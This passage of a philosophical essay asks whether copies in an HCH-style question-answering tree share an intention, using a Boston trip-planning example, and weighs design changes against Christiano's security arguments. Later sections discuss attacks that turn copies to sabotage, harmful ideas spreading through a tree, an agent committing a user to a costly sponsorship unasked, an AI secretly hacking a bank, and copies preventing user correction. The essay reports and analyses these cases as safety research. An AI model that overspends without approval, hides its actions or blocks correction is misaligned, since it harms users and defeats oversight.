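| Strong tree, all thirteen copies planning the trip | Only with a public announcement to all thirteen | Yes, if every leaf also learns of the trip |

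The third row would change if Hugh had read the request before the machine took the snapshot and had decided then that his copies would plan the trip. Every copy would remember the decision and know that the others did too. Even in the weak tree, it would be common knowledge that the trip was everyone's aim at the start, although no copy would know what progress its siblings were making.

Follow-up questions improve the strong tree's score. Suppose the root asks the stored lodging copy whether the hotel has parking. The copy remembers recommending the hotel and can tell from the question that its recommendation arrived. For the first time, two agents who both know about the hotel exist at once, and each can tell that the other knows. If the root asks about "the hotel by the station" and there are two, the copy can ask which one the root means.

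Among three siblings, private messages are less effective. If the programme copy tells the travel copy and then the lodging copy that it has given up Friday afternoon, both know, but neither knows that the other does, as with the professor's whispering. To make the change public, the programme copy would have to send one message to both and show that it had done so. A shared memory would also work if the copies know that it is shared and that the others read it. Halpern and Moses point out that if a computer's processors know only what is in their common memory, then whatever any of them knows is common knowledge. But copies of Hugh also have their own thoughts, and they may read the memory at different times.

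The strong tree also lets the root keep secrets that it couldn't keep in the weak tree. If the root consults a version of the lodging copy from before it chose the hotel, that version can't tell how many times it has been consulted. The root knows but may not tell it. The root may also have sent two different follow-ups to the version that chose the hotel, so that two copies each think they are the only one discussing it.

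## Decide what a failed condition shows

The weak tree fails several of Bratman's conditions. Its leaves can't intend the Boston plan because they have never heard of it, no copy's intention depends on another's in the way Bratman describes, and only a copy higher up can make the subplans fit. These failures don't show that the thirteen copies lack a shared intention to plan the trip.

Bratman calls his approach a "strategy of sufficiency". He wants to show that ordinary planning intentions, connected in the right way, are enough for people to act together, so he needs only one set of sufficient conditions. He allows that other psychological mechanisms may play the same role in other cases, and says we can identify that role from his building blocks. So if a tree met all five conditions, its copies would share an intention, but if it fails one, something else in the tree may play that condition's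 role.

Ludwig thinks the list asks for more than shared intention requires. He compares it to answering the question of what makes a person good by describing how to do more than duty demands. Perhaps each participant need only intend the joint activity, by way of everyone's intentions and meshing subplans. Even then, the subplans can mesh imperfectly. In his example, Sue and Jake agree to paint a house by starting on opposite sides and both working clockwise. Jake misunderstands and starts further round than Sue expects, so they paint unequal shares, but each carries on until reaching the other's starting point. They still intentionally paint the house together.

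If Ludwig is right, some of the weak tree's failures matter much more than others. The lodging copy can't find out whether the root has given up, but this may be no worse than Jake's mistake. The leaf that prices the Harbour Hotel has no intention about the trip, and having such an intention is the one condition that Ludwig and Bratman both start from.

### Three jobs to look for

*Joint Action Lecture 05*, a set of lecture notes on Bratman, suggests a test for cases his conditions leave open. Participants can share an intention without meeting the conditions, but the intention must serve the three functions he gives it: coordinating their actions, coordinating their planning, and giving them a framework for bargaining. If nothing in a tree serves these functions, its copies don't share an intention.

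The $1,320 plan is a good case to try this on, because the copies' plans clash and somebody has to do something about it:

| Job | Weak tree | Strong tree in which the root tells its three children about the trip and each other |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate action | Yes. Each copy answers a different question, and parents combine the answers | Yes |
| Coordinate planning | Only through a parent, which sets limits or replaces a plan | Yes. The programme copy gives up Friday when it hears about the late flight |
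| Frame bargaining | No. A copy can offer alternatives in its answer, but nobody can negotiate with it | Yes. The copies discuss which plan to cut, and take the trip and the $1,200 for granted |

So in the strong tree, the root and its three children pass, but the nine leaves don't unless someone tells them about the trip too. A strong tree with only a running total of the money would do less well, since the total would coordinate spending without letting the copies bargain over it.

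Coordinated action alone is weak evidence of shared intention. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, one family of models stored its half of a joint result in 48 of 50 runs without being asked. The paper applies the philosopher Luciano Floridi's phrase "agency without intelligence" to such cases, because each agent was only pursuing its own task.

The failed condition still counts against the weak tree, even though Hugh's copies mostly want the same things and so have little reason to bargain. Bratman's framework is also for deliberating together, which the copies would have reason to do because they know different things. The travel copy, for example, knows why it chose the late flight, and in the weak tree the root can't ask it.

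If the root stopped caring about the $1,200, no other copy in the weak tree would keep to it, and almost nothing would change if a leaf began to care about it. This suggests that the Boston plan depends on the root's intention, with the other twelve copies supplying answers.

### A captain and two house painters

Shapiro (2011), in *Massively Shared Agency*, argues that groups can settle their conflicts without bargaining. He imagines friends sailing from New York to Nova Scotia. On their last trip they couldn't coordinate during storms and wasted time deciding whether to stop in Maine, so this time they appoint a captain. She still has to make everyone's plans fit together, because it would be disastrous to head for Maine with a crew preparing to dock in Nova Scotia, but she can do this by giving orders, which the crew intend to follow. Shapiro thinks Bratman's conditions need only slight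 changes to allow for this.

The root resembles the captain when it tells the lodging copy to spend no more than $450. But the sailors all know where they are going, so Shapiro's next example is closer to the leaves. Abel wants his house painted and offers Baker and Charlie $1,000 each to do as he tells them. He has Baker scrape off the old paint and Charlie put on the new. Halfway through, Charlie announces that he is quitting. Baker says it makes no difference to him, since he will get his money anyway.

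Baker evidently never intended that the two of them paint the house. If he had, he would have picked up a brush, told Abel, or tried to change Charlie's mind. Yet if Charlie stays and they finish, Shapiro says, they have intentionally painted the house together. They share a plan, which somebody designed at least partly so that they could paint the house by following it. Each accepts the plan, which means he does his own part and lets the other do his. They must also settle disputes peacefully and openly, and all this must be common knowledge. In a large group, only most members need to accept the plan.

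In this example, Abel coordinates the painters' actions and plans and can settle their disputes, but they still don't share an intention. Shapiro concludes that these three jobs are the mark of acting together, and that a shared intention is only one way of getting them done. So a tree that passes the test of the three jobs may be a case of acting together without shared intention.

None of the philosophers discussed here wrote about HCH, but the weak tree probably has its best chance of passing under Shapiro's theory. The root designs the first three questions so that the answers form a plan for the trip, and its children do the same one level down. Every copy answers its own question and leaves the others to answer theirs. If Hugh understands the machine, it is common knowledge that the copies are following some plan for answering whatever the root was asked. The leaves don't know that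 the plan is for a trip to Boston, so the joint activity has to be described as "answering the root's question". The weak tree could pass under that description.

Shapiro's account may be too permissive. He also describes asking his two children to pick up their toys. Each does it only to please him, and hopes the other will ignore the request and look worse by comparison. Shapiro says they cleaned the room together. They did produce a clean room between them, but Butterfill and Sinigaglia's idea of a collective goal, which applies even to ants, already covers that. It is hard to see what else the children share.

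Shapiro says that when a project relies on people like Baker, who don't care whether it succeeds, somebody has to give them detailed instructions, and perhaps check their work, until they behave as committed people would. The agents who counted every YouTube view three times needed more instructions of this kind, and so does the leaf that reads about the marathon and reports only a room price.

### Carrying out somebody else's decision

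When the root writes a $450 limit into its question, the lodging copy seems to form a new intention after reading it. Roth (2004), in *Shared Agency and Contralateral Commitments*, offers another description. If you decide on Monday to go to a meeting on Friday, you normally just go when Friday comes, without weighing the reasons again or deciding to honour Monday's decision. If you always had to do that, there would be little point in deciding ahead. Roth thinks one person can act on another's intention in the same direct way. For example, a stranger at the scene of an accident tells you to call an ambulance, and you call one.

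The stranger has to communicate the intention to you, much as memory carries your own from Monday to Friday. You then intend to make the call, but you are carrying out the stranger's decision and needn't have worked out the reasons for it. You can still refuse if something seems wrong, just as you can change your mind about the meeting. Likewise, the lodging copy could reject the $450 limit, but that doesn't show that it must decide the matter afresh.

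Roth holds this view partly because he thinks an obvious alternative, making each person's intention conditional on the other's, fails. Suppose Bob intends to walk if Sue does, and Sue intends to walk if Bob does. Bob's intention then depends on Sue's, which depends on Bob's, so in effect he intends to walk if he intends to walk, which commits him to nothing. Likewise, two people can each intend to shoot if the other does without having decided to shoot.

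On Roth's account, Sue can decide that they will walk, and Bob can act directly on her decision. If he runs ahead, he lets her down. Because he is relying on her decision, she also owes it to him not to undermine it, for example by dawdling until they can't walk together. Often either of them could have made the decision, and one spoke first only by chance.

This fits a parent and child in the tree well. Roth says that adopting someone's conclusion is reasonable unless there is cause to doubt their competence, and the lodging copy knows the root's judgement as well as it knows its own. The root has obligations too. It would let the lodging copy down if it asked the question after it had already chosen a hotel.

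However, a copy can carry out only the intentions passed to it. The leaf receives the lodging copy's intention to find out a price, but not the root's intention to plan the trip. In the weak tree, Roth's account therefore connects each parent with its child but does not give the thirteen copies a common project. If every parent passed on the whole purpose, the root's decision could reach the leaves, but a leaf could not make decisions for any other copy.

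### Owing one another an explanation

Gilbert's theory requires obligations between participants that the weak tree seems unable to supply. In *A Simple Theory of Acting Together* (Gilbert 2022), Marta and José are walking to the bank when José stops. Marta, unlike a passer-by, is in a position to demand that he keep going or to rebuke him. José would also be at fault if he simply announced that he was going home without getting Marta's agreement.

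Gilbert explains this by a joint commitment to endorse a goal "as a body", which means pursuing it as a single agent would. To create this commitment, each party must openly express readiness to be committed with the others, and these expressions must be common knowledge. The parties can cancel the commitment only together. They can also agree in advance to let one member make such commitments for all of them. Gilbert says the theory can cover people who don't know of each other as individuals, so the size of a tree isn't an obstacle in itself.

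In the weak tree, siblings can't express anything to one another. A child could accept its parent's question only in its answer, and the child is gone once it has answered. Hugh's policy of answering questions doesn't seem to help, because he adopted it alone, before there were any copies to be committed to each other. The museum copy could drop the policy without anyone's permission.

The four copies at the top of the strong tree can come closer to a joint commitment. The root proposes a $1,200 plan, and the others agree in messages that all four can see. If the lodging copy then takes an expensive room, the travel copy can object that this isn't what they agreed. But the root can still go back to a version of the lodging copy stored before the agreement. That version has promised nothing, and the one that did may never run again. People can't get out of a joint commitment this way, because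 they can't consult an earlier version of a partner.

Bratman replies, as he does with his quartet of Ayn Rand readers, that people can have the intentions that organise a shared activity without having such obligations. Anyone who says shared intention always brings obligations has to defend a norm that explains why, and that norm would have to apply to hard cases, such as a momentary walk or a shared activity that one person forced on the other.

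Gilbert can answer that these aren't moral obligations, so even accomplices in a crime may owe it to one another to do their parts. She also allows Marta and José to have a collective goal of reaching the bank while each secretly plans to stop halfway. Bratman objects that their actual intentions would then explain why the walk breaks down, and the supposed collective goal wouldn't explain any coordination. *Creature Construction and the Morality of Shared Agency*, a response to Bratman's lecture, argues that a shared intention built out of personal intentions, as Bratman proposes, may be unstable because people can cancel their personal intentions or let them fade.

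The weak tree partly avoids that problem mechanically, because a frozen parent can't cancel anything and its child has to keep going for only 15 minutes. So obligations would add little to the tree's ability to produce an answer. They would matter to whether one copy could wrong another by giving up, and there Gilbert's verdict on the weak tree seems right.

### Thinking "we" alone

For Searle, the dancers in the park differ from the people running from the rain because each dancer has a we-intention in their head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* gives a reason to think that ordinary intentions aren't enough. You and I might each plan to visit the Taj Mahal, and know all about the other's plan, without intending to visit it together.

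Searle also wants to avoid group minds, so he holds that a brain in a vat could have any we-intention, even if the other participants don't exist. This makes his condition very easy to satisfy by copying. If Hugh thinks "we will plan this trip" at five past nine, and the machine then stores the snapshot, all thirteen copies start with a we-intention about the trip. With the earlier snapshot, the leaves have at most a we-intention to answer questions.

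Thirteen copies could all have the we-intentions Searle requires and still produce three plans that cost $1,320. Bratman and Gilbert, who disagree about much else, both object that Searle leaves out the practical relations between participants. The weak tree supports their objection, because it lacks those relations but could fully satisfy Searle's test.

### Lunch at the usual place

Some psychologists think children learn to understand other minds partly by doing things with other people. *Joint Action Lecture 05* objects that to meet Bratman's conditions, a child would already need intentions about other people's intentions and knowledge of what others know about those intentions, which is most of what acting together was supposed to teach. The lecture adds that this objection would be decisive only if there were no simpler way to do the three jobs of shared intention.

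People can sometimes coordinate without intentions about each other's intentions. For example, people who often meet for lunch at the same place can arrange it by naming a day, because their shared habits and preferences settle the other details. This works less well when the aim is new, the circumstances are unusual or the people are strangers.

Copies of Hugh share his habits. Suppose he always spends half a travel budget on getting there, a third on lodging and a sixth on everything else. If each of the root's children knew that the total was $1,200 and which part of the trip it was planning, they could separately arrive at limits of $600, $400 and $200. Their plans would then fit the budget without any messages between them. But if the cheapest flight cost $640, the lodging copy couldn't work out from habit that it needed to save $40, and someone would have to tell it.

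The philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie proposed a "lite" form of shared intention based on the kind of reasoning that Tuomela found missing from Bratman. Participants see themselves as a team, ask what the team should do, and do their parts. Hugh's copies should be good at this, since they would all reason alike. As with the budget, though, they need to know what the team is trying to do. A leaf given only a question about the Harbour Hotel can ask what "we" should do about that question, but not what "we" should do about Boston.

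### The tree or the theory

Bratman had in mind small groups of adults with stable membership and no one in charge. Perhaps the tree fails his conditions only because he didn't write them for anything like it. We can check this by looking for the same failures among people who do seem to act together.

Some conditions fail because the group is large. Shapiro argues that most employees of a company like Microsoft can't have intentions that depend on each other's, because they don't know each other exists. Yet they still accomplish things together. So when the intentions of two leaves in different branches don't depend on each other, this may show only that Bratman's condition doesn't suit large groups.

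But suppose we reduce the tree to a root and one child. Each now knows about the other, and the work needs both. The child still can't learn that its parent has changed its mind, because the parent is frozen. This failure comes from the structure of the weak tree, not the size of the group. It may not rule out shared intention, though, since Ludwig's saboteurs can't contact each other either.

Authority isn't much of an obstacle if Shapiro is right about the captain. Participants don't have to remember one another either. Shapiro mentions the masons who laid the first stones of the cathedral of Saint John the Divine in New York at the end of the nineteenth century, and those laying bricks for it when he wrote. They all participated in building it, though he wouldn't say they worked together.

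The masons presumably knew they were building a cathedral. A mason who cut a block to a given size in a distant workshop, and never heard what it was for, would still have contributed to the cathedral, and Shapiro might count him as a participant. But it would be odd to say that he intended to build it with the others. It seems odd for the same reason to say that the leaf intended the Boston plan. So the leaf's failure to intend the plan counts against the tree having a shared intention, even if the missing interdependence and common knowledge count partly against Bratman's theory.

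### Who pays for Davos?

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) uses Bratman's conditions to work out who should be liable when an AI agent causes harm. In one of the cases, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). He couldn't pay, and ended up spending nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

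Yao finds the failure in the subplans. Heyneman authorised the goal, but the agent chose a means that was never part of his plan. This resembles hiring an independent contractor, who decides how to do the job, so a court would ask who controlled or approved the means. The company behind the agent might be liable if it let the agent make large financial commitments without a spending cap or a request for confirmation.

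Yao uses the conditions only as a diagnostic and denies that today's AI systems really meet them. Yao claims that these systems form no we-intentions, have no normative commitments and can't take part in genuine common knowledge. The only source cited for all three claims is a 2004 paper, written long before AI agents could negotiate a sponsorship. The claims don't apply to Hugh's copies, who think as a human being does, but they would rule out shared intention in a tree of language models from the start.

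The arguments about we-intentions and normative commitments are weaker than they look. Bratman's theory doesn't require Searle's special kind of we-intention. Yao's version of the first condition requires only that each participant intend that they do the activity together. A model would need only ordinary intentions to meet it, and the evidence on whether models can have those is mixed. "Normative commitments" could mean obligations to other people, which Bratman thinks shared intention doesn't require. If it means the pressure to keep one's own plans coherent, we would have to see how an agent responds when its plan stops making sense.

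Halpern and Moses attribute common knowledge to networks of computers without supposing that they have minds. Yao may want something richer, but Bratman's current version requires only that the participants' attitudes be largely out in the open. Yao could still be right that no present system shares an intention with its user, but these three reasons don't establish it.

Yao says the systems instead produce a "functional illusion" of cooperation. They adjust to feedback and break goals into steps, so users trust them as they would a competent partner. But if shared intention is defined by its functions, an agent that reliably performed all of them wouldn't be creating an illusion. Heyneman's agent performed them only until its plans diverged from his. A partner who intended their subplans to mesh would have woken him, or at least waited until morning.

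Yao's proposal for the courts doesn't depend on settling any of this. The courts would read the log of instructions, messages and approvals to find where the agent departed from its task. A log of the Boston tree would contain every question and answer. It would show that the root gave the lodging copy a limit of $450 and gave the other two copies no limit, so the extra $120 is the root's mistake.

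## Change the tree so that it passes, and count the cost

A log of the Boston tree can only show afterwards who caused the extra $120. Designers could instead change the tree so that the copies plan the trip together and catch the overspending themselves. This table gives four possible changes, starting from the weak tree:

| Change | Helps to meet | Leaves unmet | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the root's purpose with every question | Each copy intends that they plan the trip | Persistence interdependence, and siblings' adjustment to each other | 26 minutes |
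| Let a parent consult the same copy again | Lasting intentions, and some dependence between parent and child | The leaves' intention to plan the trip | Up to 15 minutes per follow-up |
| Let siblings exchange messages | Meshing subplans | A reason to adjust, if the copies don't know about the trip | 24 minutes |
| Give all copies a shared memory | Openness, and a running total of costs | The intention to plan the trip, if the memory holds only figures | 39 minutes |

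The times are based on the assumptions that each copy takes two minutes to read the purpose and three to read the notes in the shared memory, and that when two siblings talk, each spends a minute on it.

### What each change does

If the root's exact words accompany every question, the leaf pricing the Harbour Hotel knows that two people are visiting Boston on $1,200, so it has a reason to mention the marathon. Repeating the words unchanged also avoids the losses from each supervisor rewriting its instructions. If Hugh always attaches the purpose, every copy can infer that the others have read it too. But the leaf still can't find out whether the root has given up.

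Sending the full chain of questions would add more reading in a deep tree. If each question takes a minute to read, a copy on the fifteenth level would spend all its time reading.

Consulting a copy again can save time. When the three plans came to $1,320, the root could have asked the original travel copy about an earlier flight. That would have taken at most 15 minutes, compared with 60 for a new copy and its leaves. The root could also tell that copy that the trip was off. But for a child to learn this while still working, its parent has to stay awake and be able to reach it. The designers would also have to stop the root from going back to a version of the copy that hadn't yet committed to anything.

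Siblings need to coordinate as well as talk. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) distinguishes communication, in which agents pass messages, from coordination, which directs what they do. The travel copy communicates when it reports a late arrival, but the plans fit only if somebody then changes one of them. Each copy below the root has two siblings, so talking to both takes it two minutes, or 24 minutes across all twelve copies. If all 78 pairs in the tree talked, they would use 156 minutes and leave each copy with three.

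A shared memory needn't send every note to every agent. In a 200-agent simulation described in *Semantic Fusion* (2026), an update that concerned a tenth of the agents took 21 messages instead of 201. The simulation tested only the overhead of sending updates, so it doesn't show whether the agents would plan better. In the Boston tree, the hotel's price might go only to the root and its three children. The leaves would have less to read, but the price would no longer be out in the open for them.

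If all 13 copies spend 5 of their 15 minutes reading the purpose and the notes, 130 of the original 195 minutes remain. Messages between siblings reduce this to 106. The nine leaves account for 45 of the 65 minutes of reading, although a leaf that looks up one price benefits least from it.

The thirteen copies could meet Bratman's conditions if all four changes were made, parents stayed awake and in touch, and returning to earlier versions were banned. The copies would still have to adopt the trip as their own aim, but they probably would if Hugh would do so after reading the request.

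### The case for small questions

The changes also make the tree less safe. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano explains why he wants each copy to see very little. He expects copies of himself to cooperate honestly, but one of them might, perhaps once in a million days, feel an irresistible urge to cause destruction. A large group can cope with one such failure because the other copies are very unlikely to fail at the same time.

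An *attack*, in Christiano's sense, is a series of messages that makes a copy stop cooperating, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the group. Adding copies doesn't help, because every copy that reads the same argument will turn to sabotage.

His remedy is to divide questions into pieces too simple to contain an attack. He imagines picking questions at random, using any method that isn't malicious, and defines the complexity of a question *Q* as

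*k*(*Q*) = −log *μ*(*Q*)

where *μ*(*Q*) is the probability of picking *Q*. With logarithms to base 2, a question that he would pick once in 1,024 tries has a complexity of 10. Suppose the simplest attack on one copy has a complexity of 40, and the copies can divide any question more complex than 30 into simpler ones. They can then answer hard questions without any copy reading something complex enough to be an attack.

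This requires the pieces to be simpler than the original question. Half the time, Christiano's random method picks a larger question and then one of the *N* subquestions that come up in answering it. If many larger questions lead to the same subquestion, the method is more likely to pick that subquestion than any one of them, so the subquestion is simpler. His argument works as long as no larger question accounts for more than 1/(2*N*) of the total probability of all the larger questions that lead to the subquestion. When a parent asks three questions, as in the Boston tree, the limit is one in six.

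Someone might ask the price of a room at the Harbour Hotel for a holiday, a conference, a survey or many other purposes, so a bare question about it could easily stay within this limit. If the question comes with the root's purpose, the leaf knows which larger question it is helping to answer. That information lets the leaf intend the Boston plan, but it also removes Christiano's reason for thinking the leaf's question is simpler. This doesn't prove that informing the leaf is dangerous, because Christiano says his definition of complexity can't be quite right, and a subquestion may be simpler for other reasons.

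Small questions are also easier to test. Christiano estimates that someone who produces a question every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, produces about 200,000 a year, so ten people produce 2 million. He expects people who deliberately look for attacks to find them at least ten to a thousand times as often as random picking would. He therefore thinks a team could test whether 100 million random questions contain an attack. He would feel fairly safe relying on that many questions, but not on 10³⁰.

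A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 100 million two-word phrases and more than 10³⁰ eight-word phrases. Most of these are nonsense, so testing only sensible questions would leave room for longer ones. But a copy that reads 200 words a minute for five minutes reads 1,000 words, and nobody could test every sensible text of that length.

William Saunders, an AI alignment researcher, calls a copy limited to a small set of inputs a low-bandwidth overseer. Hugh could write down his answer to every input in the set, and a lookup table could then replace him. A table has no plans, so a tree of these tables would have no individual intentions to connect. The designs that are easiest to test are therefore among the least able to share an intention.

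Keeping the copies separate also limits how far an attack can spread. In the weak tree, a misled leaf can send one answer to its parent, which may notice that something is wrong. If the leaf writes to a shared memory instead, its text can reach twelve other copies with the same weaknesses.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a simple model of the value of checking. Suppose each of thirteen copies has a 2% chance of making an error, and one uncaught error spoils the result. Without checks, the group fails 1 − 0.98¹³ ≈ 23% of the time. If a coordinator catches three in four errors, the failure rate falls to 1 − 0.995¹³ ≈ 6%. The model assumes that errors are independent, but copies of Hugh might all misread the same word in the same way, and their parent, also Hugh, might miss the error too.

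### Wei Dai's objection

Wei Dai, who has often questioned Christiano's plan, doubts that copies can be helpful when they see so little. In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, he compares helping a person to translating a text. A translator can't list everything she knows about French, and can use some of it only when she reads a whole sentence. If several translators each see only a fragment, they can't use that knowledge. Christiano accepts this and concedes that a system that divides the work this way might eventually be able to do little more than recommend a dictionary.

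Dai thinks people's knowledge of how to be helpful works in the same way. Someone who sees a whole request can notice that it is ambiguous, guess what the requester meant, and weigh that against what else they care about. Copies that see only pieces would take requests too literally without realising it. But larger pieces could contain an attack, so Dai saw no clear way for an AI to learn to be helpful safely.

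For example, a user might ask an AI to make money, and the AI might secretly hack into a bank without knowing that the user would object. Christiano calls this a failure of competence, and thinks a capable system could probably avoid it. He would consider it a failure of corrigibility if the AI had hidden the hacking *because* it expected the user to correct it. Dai later noted that he had used "corrigibility" in a somewhat different sense from Christiano.

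In the same discussion, Saunders describes a trade-off. Copies with more information could be generally competent but might stop trying to help, while tightly restricted copies might reliably try to help but not be competent enough to do it. He is unsure whether any design in between would be good enough at both.

The leaf that reports a room price but leaves out the marathon is an example of Dai's problem. It also fits Christiano's distinction, because the leaf is trying to help but the travellers will still find the roads closed.

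Christiano's advice about wording suggests a partial remedy. He says that a copy asking for the fastest way to make the user some toast might also ask for its pros and cons. The lodging copy could ask, "What does a double room cost in early June, and is there anything a guest should know?" The leaf would then have a reason to report the marathon without being told about the trip. It still wouldn't intend the Boston plan, but its answer would improve the plan. The broader question wouldn't help the leaf spot a problem that only someone who knew the travellers' plans could recognise.

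### If one assistant can do the whole job

A reader of Christiano's proposals raised a different objection, this one to letting someone consult the same assistant repeatedly. After enough rounds of iterated amplification, an AI assistant may be better at the whole job than the person using it. The person could then just keep telling it to continue and would have no reason to divide the question or manage anyone, so it would be unclear what the human contributed.

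The reader acknowledged that this might still work. But one powerful assistant would be thinking for a long time without the division into small questions that was meant to keep the system secure. The designers could tell the person not to use the assistant this way, but that would sacrifice some of its ability for security.

Christiano's reply to a related question from Dai answers only part of this. Dai asked why anyone would use people as "human transistors" to carry out small mechanical steps that a programmer could code. Christiano's main reason was that amplification might make a useful but extremely slow algorithm fast enough to compete with other AI systems. He also said that even people restricted to small inputs can do more than hand-written code. Dai pointed out that the gain in speed doesn't require a human, since an algorithm could serve as the starting point.

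A better reason to involve people is that they can do more than hand-written code, but that reason no longer applies once an assistant can do everything they can. People could still choose the question and decide when to stop, which might matter a great deal for safety even if they contributed nothing to the answer.

The objection is weaker when every agent is a copy of Hugh, because the lodging copy is no better at planning than the root. It also shows that an intention can last without anyone sharing it. If the root asks the lodging copy to plan the flights and museums too, and that copy does all the planning, the trip is largely one agent's plan.

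### A shared plan or separate lives

The best safety argument for sharing an intention is that, as Christiano acknowledges, a group of cooperative copies may not be cooperative as a whole. Suppose two copies are given questions that sound harmless. One answers "What does the user want?" and the other answers "What behaviour is best according to those values?" The first answer will be incomplete, and the second copy may recommend whatever best satisfies it, including preventing the user from correcting the mistake.

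Christiano would ask the second copy what it *should do*, given a best guess about the user's values. A copy that knows this is only a guess, and intends to help the user, has a reason to reject a step that would prevent correction. If every copy had this intention, they could catch such steps anywhere in the tree, and it would be easier to say in what sense the group was trying to help. But a copy can object to a harmful step only if it recognises the harm, and a short, self-contained question may not provide enough context for that.

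Shared intentions are useful because they resist reconsideration and because each participant's commitment supports the others', but if thirteen copies adopt a mistaken aim, the same features help them pursue it. A copy that begins to doubt the plan may carry on because the twelve others seem committed to it, even though all thirteen got their confidence from the same Hugh.

Christiano also worries that a group may select for ideas that spread well, and that some of these ideas could come to pursue harmful goals of their own. Even in the weak tree, a copy might write that the root urgently needs to know something, and one parent after another might believe it and pass it up the tree. With a lasting memory, such a message could outlast every copy that believed it and reach copies that had nothing to do with the original question.

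For a task like the Boston trip, it seems reasonable to share the purpose among the root and its three children and keep the leaves' questions small. If these four copies each spend five minutes reading, 175 of the 195 minutes remain. Showing the request to the three children adds little risk, because the root has to read it anyway, and a request that could mislead Hugh would already have misled the root. Their notes to one another are a new risk, so the designers should delete the notes and end all four copies once the plan is finished, which would also end the shared intention.

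Meta-execution rules out this compromise, since its security depends on no copy reading the whole request, including the root.
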